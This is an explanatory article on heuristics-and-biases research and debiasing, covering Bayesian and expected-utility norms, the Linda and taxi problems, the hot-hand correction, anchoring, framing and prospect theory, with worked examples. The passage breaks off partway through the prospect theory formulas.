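# Heuristics and biases, debiasing, and the possible costs of extreme rationality

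## What counts as a bias, and what extreme rationality means

Research on heuristics and biases is the study of the shortcuts people take when they judge probabilities and make choices, and of the errors those shortcuts lead to. The Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began it in the early 1970s. Their 1974 survey of the first results, published in *Science*, had over 19,000 citations by 2014, according to Hahn and Harris (2014) in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. Other researchers have since worked on debiasing, which means trying to reduce such errors by training people or by changing the situation in which they decide. Much of this work assumes that a person with fewer biases is better off. Some psychologists, evolutionary theorists and philosophers doubt this, as do some people who have tried hard to rid themselves of bias.

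### Heuristics, biases and norms

A heuristic is a simple rule for making a judgment or choice without using all the available information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, use nearly the same definition and add that the process may be conscious or unconscious. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, gave an example from eyesight, where objects appear closer the more sharply people see them. This rule has some validity, because within any one scene the distant things do look less sharp. But it ignores the state of the air, so people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probabilities in much the same way, with rules that are generally useful but sometimes produce severe errors.

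A bias is a systematic departure, in one direction, from a stated standard of correct judgment or choice, called the norm. The word does not have its everyday meaning here of prejudice against a person or group. For the hazy hillside, the norm is easy to find because anyone can measure the distance. For most judgments of probability, nobody can measure the right answer, so psychologists have to take a norm from mathematics.

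The word "systematic" matters. Someone who guesses too high as often as too low is inaccurate but has no bias. Statisticians make the distinction exact. The bias of a method of estimation is the average of its estimates, over many samples, minus the true value, and its average squared error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the scatter of the estimates from one sample to the next. A method with a small bias and little scatter can therefore come closer to the truth than a method with no bias. Suppose a doctor tests five people for a disease and finds no cases. The obvious estimate of the disease's frequency is 0 out of 5, and the method behind it is unbiased. A second method adds one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person to every sample, which gives 1 out of 7. This method is biased because it pulls every estimate towards one half.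 Yet if all true frequencies from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its mean squared error is 1/42, compared with 1/30 for the unbiased method. Hahn and Harris use this pair of estimators to argue that "biased" does not mean "bad", even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

In the same example, the second method guesses too high for rare diseases and too low for common ones, so a researcher who looked at only one group would call it alarmist or complacent, depending on the group. Hahn and Harris therefore want evidence of a bias to cover a wide range of cases. They also point out that demonstrating a bias usually doesn't establish how serious it is. Tversky and Kahneman were very good at devising short problems on which a certain answer breaks a rule of probability, but these problems don't measure how much the error harms people in ordinary life.

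### The norm for belief and the norm for choice

The usual norm for belief comes from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out, the theory has two core norms. A person's credences at any moment ought to obey the laws of probability, so that, for instance, the credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. And on learning some new evidence, the person ought to drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, and scale up the remaining ones in proportion until they again add up to 1. Bayes' rule gives the result:

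P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H), the prior, is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* works through an example of a drug test. In a population where 3% of people use heroin, the test comes out positive for 95% of users and 10% of non-users. Joe, a random member of the population, tests positive. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.95 × 0.03 for users plus 0.10 × 0.97 for non-users, or 0.1255. Users account for 0.0285 of that, so the probability that Joe uses heroin is 0.0285 / 0.1255, or about 23%. The positive result raises the probability from 3% to 23%, but Joe is still probably not a user, because non-users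 are so numerous that most positive results come from them.

With a norm of this kind, an experimenter can find an error without knowing the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Nobody knows the correct probability for any one sketch. But both groups read the same sketches, so by Bayes' rule their odds on "engineer" should have differed by a factor of (70/30) divided by (30/70), which is 5.44. The two groups gave essentially the same answers, so at least one group was not following Bayes' rule.

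One old argument for accepting the norm is about betting. Suppose a person's credence in rain is 0.75 and their credence in no rain is 0.30. If credences guide bets, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $105 and together pay back exactly $100 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Some philosophers object that a sure loss of money is a practical reason and has nothing to do with truth. They prefer an argument from accuracy, which is that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, another set is closer to the truth however things turn out. Neither argument determines which prior a person should start from. Two people can obey both core norms, start from different priors and continue to disagree, and Bayesians are divided over how freely a person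 may choose a prior.

The norm for choice is the maximising of expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a person prefers one outcome to others, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the person does A, U(o) is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the sky stays clear and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10, or 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, and this is the right choice even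 if it turns out not to rain, because the norm applies to what the walker knew when setting out. Suppose instead that the utilities were 4 for taking the umbrella, 8 for leaving it in clear weather and 2 for leaving it in rain. Their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now be the better choice, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The right choice therefore depends on the strength of a person's preferences as well as their order.

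Utilities in this sense need not be selfish, and they are not amounts of money. A person who would rather die than let a child die can be maximising expected utility. Some philosophers treat the norm as fundamental, holding that choosing means to one's ends simply is maximising expected utility. But it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that a person cannot compare, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. An experimenter's claim that people choose wrongly depends on the norm as well as on what the people did.

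Bayes' rule belongs to epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Expected utility belongs to instrumental rationality, which means choosing what best serves one's own aims, given one's beliefs. A person can be rational in one sense but not the other. For example, someone who expects rain because of a dream, and so takes an umbrella, has an unjustified belief but makes a sensible choice given that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside whether a person's desires are appropriate and their beliefs reasonable.

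Both differ from fitness, the expected reproductive success that natural selection rewards. A couple who use contraception because they want no children are serving their own aims well, but their fitness is zero. Even if evolution shaped human judgment to raise fitness, that judgment may not serve what a person now wants or give a true picture of the world.

### Ideals, procedures and two kinds of thinking

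Both norms are ideals that describe where a good reasoner ends up, not the steps for getting there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credences ought to change *as if* a person had zeroed and rescaled them, but other procedures could have the same effect. A walker who sees a grey sky and takes an umbrella has chosen as the formula recommends without multiplying anything. A walker who draws up a table of outcomes can still do badly, by guessing the chance of rain wrongly and taking so long that they miss the bus.

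No one could follow these ideals as instructions. That would require credences that are as precise as real numbers and fit together exactly, and certainty about every logical truth, including theorems nobody has yet proved. Critics say this disqualifies the norms, since no one can have a duty to do the impossible. Defenders answer that people can sensibly strive towards an ideal they will never reach. That may be right, but striving means using an actual procedure, which takes time and can go wrong, and the procedure does not automatically share the ideal's merits.

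Psychologists sort the ways people think into two broad kinds. Intuition gives an answer without conscious effort, as when someone sees 2 + 2 or notices anger in a voice. Deliberation is slow and takes conscious effort, as when someone works out 17 × 24 on paper. Kahneman popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for them. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan describes the first as rapid, emotional and prone to bias, and the second as more reflective and, "it is said", more accurate. The two systems are not separate parts of the brain, and most real thinking mixes them. Practice can also make a deliberate skill intuitive, so a chess master sees at a glance a good move that a beginner could find only by long analysis, if at all. Deliberation does not guarantee that someone follows the norms of good reasoning, since a person can carefully apply the wrong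 formula.

### Extreme rationality and its possible costs

The term "extreme rationality" comes from outside academic psychology. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander introduced it in 2009 for the techniques and theories a person learns through deliberate, formal study of reasoning, beyond what an intelligent, science-literate person already has without such training. The context was two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog with the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 as a community blog for improving both epistemic and instrumental rationality.

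Alexander's definition measures extreme rationality against a rather high baseline. Someone who knows that a handful of cases proves little, and who checks a surprising claim before acting on it, has only ordinary good sense. Extreme rationality begins roughly with someone who writes down a numerical credence, revises it by Bayes' rule and keeps score of past forecasts. Hardly anyone disputes the value of ordinary good sense, but people disagree about whether going further is worthwhile. Alexander himself argued that it brings little practical success.

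Whether that step can do harm depends partly on what "rational" means. If it means whatever best serves a person's aims, then rationality can't do harm. When someone spends three weeks comparing kettles and regrets it, the rational choice was to buy the first decent kettle, and any other example can be answered the same way. That answer is correct under this definition, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to study probability theory or make fewer decisions by feel. The claim that rationality can do harm makes sense only as a claim about particular things people do in its name: deliberating, calculating, correcting their biases, and trying to hold accurate beliefs. People can do more or less of each, and researchers can study the effects.

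The costs could arise in four ways. Thinking takes time and attention, and sometimes leads to a worse choice than a simple rule or first impression would. Natural selection favors fitness, not accuracy, so some biases may exist because they were useful, and a person who removes them may lose the benefit. Other people may be less trusting of someone who visibly calculates, especially when they expect loyalty or affection. Finally, errors sometimes offset each other, so a person who corrects only some of them can end up worse off, which writers on LessWrong call the "valley of bad rationality".

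## Errors in judging probability, and the dispute over them

These costs matter only if people make the errors. The best-known evidence that they do comes from questions about probability, and psychologists and philosophers have argued about it since the early 1980s.

### How an easier question replaces a harder one

Suppose someone reads that a man is shy, tidy and fond of detail, and must judge how likely he is to be a librarian. A proper answer depends on how many men are librarians, how many have other jobs, and what share of each group fits the description. Few people know these figures, but it is easy to tell that the man sounds like a librarian. Tversky and Kahneman hypothesized that people answer this easier question instead and give the result as a probability. They called this shortcut representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles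 the typical case. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) studied a second shortcut, availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Both shortcuts work much of the time, since common things tend to be typical and easy to remember. They fail when something increases resemblance or ease of recall without increasing probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students whether it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. In a different group, 83% said that more actresses voted Democratic than had divorced that often. So people can tell the two questions apart when asked directly about numbers. Tversky and Kahneman thought people often substitute resemblance for probability without intending to, because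 a description automatically prompts a judgment of resemblance, which then pulls the estimate of probability towards it.

They tested availability by giving students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "-ing" listed 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter listed 2.9. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second kind must be at least as common as the first. Other students estimated how many words of one kind or the other appear in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "-ing", almost three times the 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

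### Small samples

Tversky and Kahneman began by studying the intuitions of professional researchers. For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), they handed out a questionnaire at two meetings of psychologists and got 84 replies. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed a theory with a z value of 2.23. A z value is the distance of a result from zero, measured in standard errors, and researchers call a result significant when z passes a conventional threshold. Respondents estimated the chance that a further 10 people, analysed separately, would give a significant result. The median estimate was 85%.

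The right answer is about 48%. With nothing else to go on, the best estimate of the true effect is the one already observed. Because z grows with the square root of the sample size, a group half as large should give a z of about 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58. This is just below the second test's threshold of 1.645, so the chance of a significant result is slightly under half. Only 9 of the 84 psychologists gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

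By the law of large numbers, a very large random sample will almost certainly resemble the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman found that psychologists expected the same of small samples, and jokingly called this a belief in the law of small numbers. People also expect chance to correct itself, which produces the gambler's fallacy: after a run of heads, tails seems due. Suppose the mean IQ of a city's schoolchildren is 100, and the first child tested in a random sample of 50 scores 150. Many people still expect the sample to average 100. But the other 49 children should average 100 regardless of the first child's score, so the expected mean is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, or 101.

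Researchers who trust small samples run studies that are too small. Tversky and Kahneman cited a review by the statistician Jacob Cohen, who found that the studies in one volume of a psychology journal had, on average, a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The basic finding has also held up with money at stake. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid people for their judgments about coin flips. Participants overestimated how often short sequences split evenly between heads and tails, and underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to half heads.

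### Base rates and the taxi problem

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population. Resemblance does not depend on the base rate, so a shy, tidy man sounds just as much like a librarian whether librarians are common or rare.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of "Tom W.", a clever, orderly and rather cold young man with a taste for corny puns. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A second group ranked the fields by how similar he was to their typical student, and a third group estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity ranking and −0.65 with the estimated sizes of the fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities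 or education, which by the third group's estimates had about three times as many students. The psychology students were told that the sketch came from personality tests Tom took at school, yet they thought such tests would identify the right field only 23% of the time.

In Kahneman and Tversky's study of engineers and lawyers, described earlier, the average estimate that a person was an engineer was 55% in the group told that the pool had 70 engineers and 50% in the group told it had 30. The gap was small but too consistent to be chance, so the participants gave the base rate some weight, though far too little. When they had no sketch, they used the base rate correctly and answered 70% and 30%. Kahneman and Tversky then gave them a sketch of "Dick", which they had written to contain no clue to his job, and the median answer in both groups was 50%. The useless sketch led people to ignore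 a base rate they had used correctly without one.

Medical training offers limited protection against errors in judging probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe a question that other researchers asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it is wrongly positive in 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Almost half answered 95%, and only 11 gave the correct answer, about 2%. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so someone with a positive result has about a 1 in 51 chance of having the disease, assuming the test never misses a case.

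The taxi problem, also from Tversky and Kahneman, has the same structure. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

Two things could have produced the report "Blue". The cab may have been Blue and the witness right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80, or 0.12. Or it may have been Green and the witness wrong, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.17. Bayes' rule divides the first by the total:

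P(Blue | witness says Blue) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41

The cab was probably Green, even though a fairly reliable witness said it was Blue, because the share of cabs that are Green is higher than the witness's accuracy. Most people put the chance that it was Blue at 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores how common each color is.

The calculation is easier to follow with whole cabs. Imagine 100 cabs, of which 15 are Blue and 85 are Green. The witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and 17 of the 85 Green cabs "Blue", so only 12 of the 29 cabs called Blue are Blue. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who became Tversky and Kahneman's main critic, calls such counts natural frequencies. They already contain the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that putting problems of this kind into natural frequencies raised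 the share of correct solutions from about one in six to nearly half. The usual gain is smaller. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found average success rates of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

People's use of base rates also depends on how a problem is presented. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the taxi problem so that the companies were equal in size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%. They argued that an accident rate suggests a cause, reckless Green drivers, while a share of the city's cabs does not. People used base rates more in the engineers-and-lawyers problem when Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank let them watch the descriptions being drawn at random, which earlier participants had only read about. "Base-rate neglect" is therefore a poor name for something people do to varying degrees,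 though Tversky and Kahneman used "neglect" to include giving the base rate some weight but far too little.

### The Linda problem

The most famous and most disputed of these experiments concerns a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, clever and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination, and joined protests against nuclear power. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates to choose the more probable of two statements. The first was that Linda works as a bank teller, and the second was that she has this job and is also an active feminist. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

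This cannot be right, whatever Linda is like. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the probability of being both cannot exceed the probability of being a bank teller:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for violations of this rule in a direct comparison. They explained the error by saying that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people's rankings of probability did match their rankings of resemblance almost exactly. When Tversky and Kahneman told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

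They then tried to make the error go away:

| Version of the Linda problem | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| The same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a $10 prize | 56% |
| Rate each on the scale; graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

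Another group read an argument for each answer. The first was that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument persuaded 65% of them. Experts made the same error in their own subject. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung was likely to have. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

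Asking for counts instead of percentages did reduce the error. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The rate fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when students also had to say first how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman reported this effect themselves, and Gigerenzer later built much of his case on it.

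### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments cannot show human reasoning to be irrational. Linguists work out the grammar of a language from what its speakers find acceptable, and Cohen held that the rules of good reasoning likewise come from the considered intuitions of ordinary people. If so, those rules cannot show that the intuitions are mistaken. An experiment might reveal a slip, like a slip of the tongue, or show that people had never learned some piece of mathematics. Otherwise, Cohen thought, the experimenter has most likely applied the wrong rule. In the taxi problem, for instance, the court wants to know about one cab on one night, and the number of cabs a company owns is not evidence of that cab's tendency to be in an accident. On this view, people who answer 80% are right.

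The Linda problem is a difficulty for Cohen's general argument because people's intuitions about it conflict. Most people accept that a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, but then break this rule when they judge Linda. Anyone who builds a set of rules from these intuitions has to reject some of them, and the rejected ones are errors by the person's own standards. Tversky and Kahneman similarly called a judgment a fallacy if most people who made it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake and should have known better. When they pointed out the conjunction error to 24 doctors who had made it, the doctors did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The conjunction rule also holds in Cohen's own alternative theory of probability.

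Cohen's objection to the taxi problem is better. The answer of 41% assumes that any one Blue cab was as likely to have the accident as any one Green cab, which the problem doesn't state. Doubting this breaks no law of probability. But the version with accident rates includes the information Cohen wanted, and the answer there is again 41%, while people's median answer was 60%. Reasonable doubt about whether the base rate is relevant may explain much of the original error, but it can't explain all of it.

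### Gigerenzer's objections and the replies

Gigerenzer (1991) credited Kahneman and Tversky with making judgment under uncertainty a central topic of psychology, but denied that the participants' answers were errors. Many statisticians define probability as the relative frequency of an event in a long series of cases. Linda is a single case, so on this definition "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning, and no answer to the question can break a rule of probability.

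Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call this statement true, not meaningless. Their reply seems right for the Linda problem, which asks only for a comparison. It is weaker for problems that ask for an exact number, such as the engineers and lawyers problem, although participants there had a definite pool of 100 people to think about.

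Another objection is that people may interpret the question as they would in ordinary conversation. In everyday English "probable" can mean plausible or well supported, and listeners normally assume that speakers mention things because they matter. People who have just heard about Linda's politics may reasonably conclude that the question is about her politics. They may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement."

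Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these readings. On the nine-point scale, people rate each statement separately and so have no reason to read "not a feminist" into the first one, but 82% still made the error. Of 62 doctors asked how they had understood the rare symptom, 60 said it was one of the patient's symptoms and not the only one. In a bet on rolls of a die, described without the word "probability", 65% of the students who played for real money chose a sequence that could not come up unless a rival sequence did too. They preferred it because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

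Still, misreading and lack of care probably explain part of the 85% error rate, which dropped by almost 30 points when people thought about a bet. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that even mild financial incentives lowered the error rate, and that it fell further when participants could discuss the problem with others.

Gigerenzer's most influential claim was that errors shrink or vanish when people reason about frequencies. When Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, the conjunction error disappeared. In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky argued that seeing both questions together gives people a strong hint that the second number can't be larger than the first. People who saw both questions mostly avoided the error, but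 when separate groups each saw only one, the group estimating feminist bank tellers gave a higher average than the group estimating bank tellers.

Gigerenzer answered that a word like "representativeness" explains little unless someone specifies how the process works and when people use it. He went on to study exactly specified rules, some of which predict better than more complicated methods. The dispute was heated, but Gigerenzer's critique concerned only two of the twelve biases in the 1974 survey, as Collins notes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

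### A joint experiment and its replication

Hertwig had a further explanation for the 1996 result. "And" does not always mean an overlap. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, for example, invites both groups. If some participants took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, their higher number was correct. Hertwig asked students in Munich to picture 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were "bank tellers" and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The error disappeared with the clearer wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average estimate was 125.

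Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that the second phrase would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. In each of three experiments, separate groups each estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. The experiments differed in the fillers, unrelated categories such as high school teachers that participants also estimated.

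Twenty years later Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people recruited online. They registered their plan in advance and used no fillers. The average estimates were:

| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers | 2021 replication: no filler |
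|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the first and third experiments the error appeared with both phrases, as Kahneman had predicted. In the second it appeared only with the ambiguous one, as Hertwig had predicted. Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much. Kahneman suggested afterwards that people read a question more closely when it appears alone, while Hertwig suggested that fillers distort the estimates by leading people to make comparisons. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people override the heuristic under some conditions, but they still disagreed about the theory.

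The replication had the same design as the second experiment but found the error equally with both phrases, at an effect size of about 0.5. This counts against the ambiguity explanation and leaves little for Kahneman's account of the second experiment to explain. Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson had reached a similar result by checking directly what people took "and" to mean. Most understood it as an overlap, and most of those still made the error.

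But Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a second story, about a rebellious craftsman called James, and there the error didn't appear. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like James were Republicans, and that about 15 were both Republicans and artists. One possible reason is that James was a weaker stereotype. Participants thought 36 in 100 men like him were artists, whereas 58 in 100 women like Linda were feminists. Resemblance may not be the whole explanation even for Linda. When asked about the American population in general, with no description, participants gave a slightly higher percentage for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

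The conjunction error is real and can be large, but its size depends a good deal on the story used, so the 85% rate in the original experiment does not show how common the mistake is in daily life.

### The hot hand

In one well-known case, researchers who said that other people misjudged chance had misjudged it themselves. Many basketball fans and players believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky looked for this effect in the shooting records of the Philadelphia 76ers, a professional team, and found no sign of it. Game records are hard to interpret because defenders guard a successful player more closely, so they also had 26 college players take about 100 shots each from spots where they usually made half. The players did only a few percentage points better after three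 hits in a row than after three misses, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion caused by belief in the law of small numbers, which leads people to see streaks in random sequences because they expect chance to alternate more than it does.

For 30 years this was a standard example of a bias. Then the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo noticed a mistake in the comparison, which they published in 2018. It had seemed obvious that, if a player's shots are like coin flips, the proportion of hits after a run of hits should on average equal the player's overall rate. In a finite sequence it doesn't, and three flips of a fair coin are enough to show it. The eight possible sequences are equally likely. For each one, take the flips that come straight after a head and work out what proportion of them are heads:

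| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | none | undefined |
| TTT | 0 | none | undefined |

In six of the sequences, at least one flip follows a head. The proportion of heads among those flips, averaged over the six sequences, is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6, which is 5/12 or about 42%. The coin is still fair, and across all the sequences 4 of the 8 flips that follow a head are heads. The average of the proportions is lower because it gives each sequence equal weight, although HHH and HHT each contain two of these flips and the others only one. Three of the four heads are in HHH and HHT, where each flip counts half as much.

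The same thing happens with a player's 100 shots. For a shooter who makes half of them at random, the expected hit rate is about 46% after three hits in a row and about 54% after three misses. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had assumed that chance alone would produce equal hit rates, but a player with no hot hand should appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this and found a hot hand in the study's own data, with the college players shooting more than 10 percentage points better after three hits than after three misses.

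The fans were therefore right that the hot hand exists, but they may have exaggerated it. In the 1985 survey, they guessed that a player who makes half of their shots would make 61% after a single hit and 42% after a single miss. In the experiment, the players' success rates after a single hit and after a single miss differed by only about one percentage point, and the correction for such short streaks is small.

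## Anchoring, framing and loss aversion, and how well they replicate

Many of the field's best-known findings concern rough estimates of quantities and choices between options, not judgments of probability. Researchers have repeated several of these experiments on a far larger scale than the Linda problem, so we can say which have held up and how large the effects are.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In their 1974 review, Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They spun the wheel in front of the participants and asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% in the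 group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence should change a credence only if it is more likely on some hypotheses than on others. A random wheel is equally likely to stop at 65 whatever share of the United Nations African countries make up, so P(E | H) equals P(E) and the credence should not change. (Kahneman later revealed that the wheel stopped only at 10 or 65, but the participants did not know this.) The median estimates were 20 points apart, which is 36% of the 55-point gap between the anchors.

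Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring happens because people start from the anchor and adjust too little. People can also produce an anchor themselves by starting a calculation they don't finish. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group given 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group given the same numbers in rising order, where the first few steps give a smaller result. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought this also explained why people are too optimistic about plans. If a project needs seven independent steps to succeed and each has a 90% chance, the whole project has a 48% chance, but people's estimates stay too close to 90%. Some psychologists have since argued that adjusting too little can be an efficient use of mental effort.

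### Framing

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by a change in how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. The students chose between two programmes, which one group read about in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths:

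| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving no one: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 600 people are in danger, saving 200 of them is the same outcome as letting 400 die. Expected utility depends only on outcomes and their probabilities, so whatever value a person places on lives, the certain option must be better than the gamble in both wordings or in neither. Unlike in the taxi problem, people can see the inconsistency without settling a disputed prior. Each wording was read by a different group, but if the groups were alike on average, at least half of the people would have switched between the certain option and the gamble had they read the other wording.

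The psychologist David Mandel objected in 2014 that the two wordings may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, and most of his participants took it to mean that at least 200 would be saved. When he wrote "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared.

This objection may explain a good part of the disease result, but it does not apply to another of the 1981 experiments, which used exact sums of money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of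 winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better by $10 whatever happens. When another group of 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with real payments produced a similar pattern.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, a theory of risky choices, in 1979. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their present situation, instead of valuing their total wealth. They also give too much weight to outcomes with small probabilities and too little to those with moderate or large ones.

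Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory exact formulas. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

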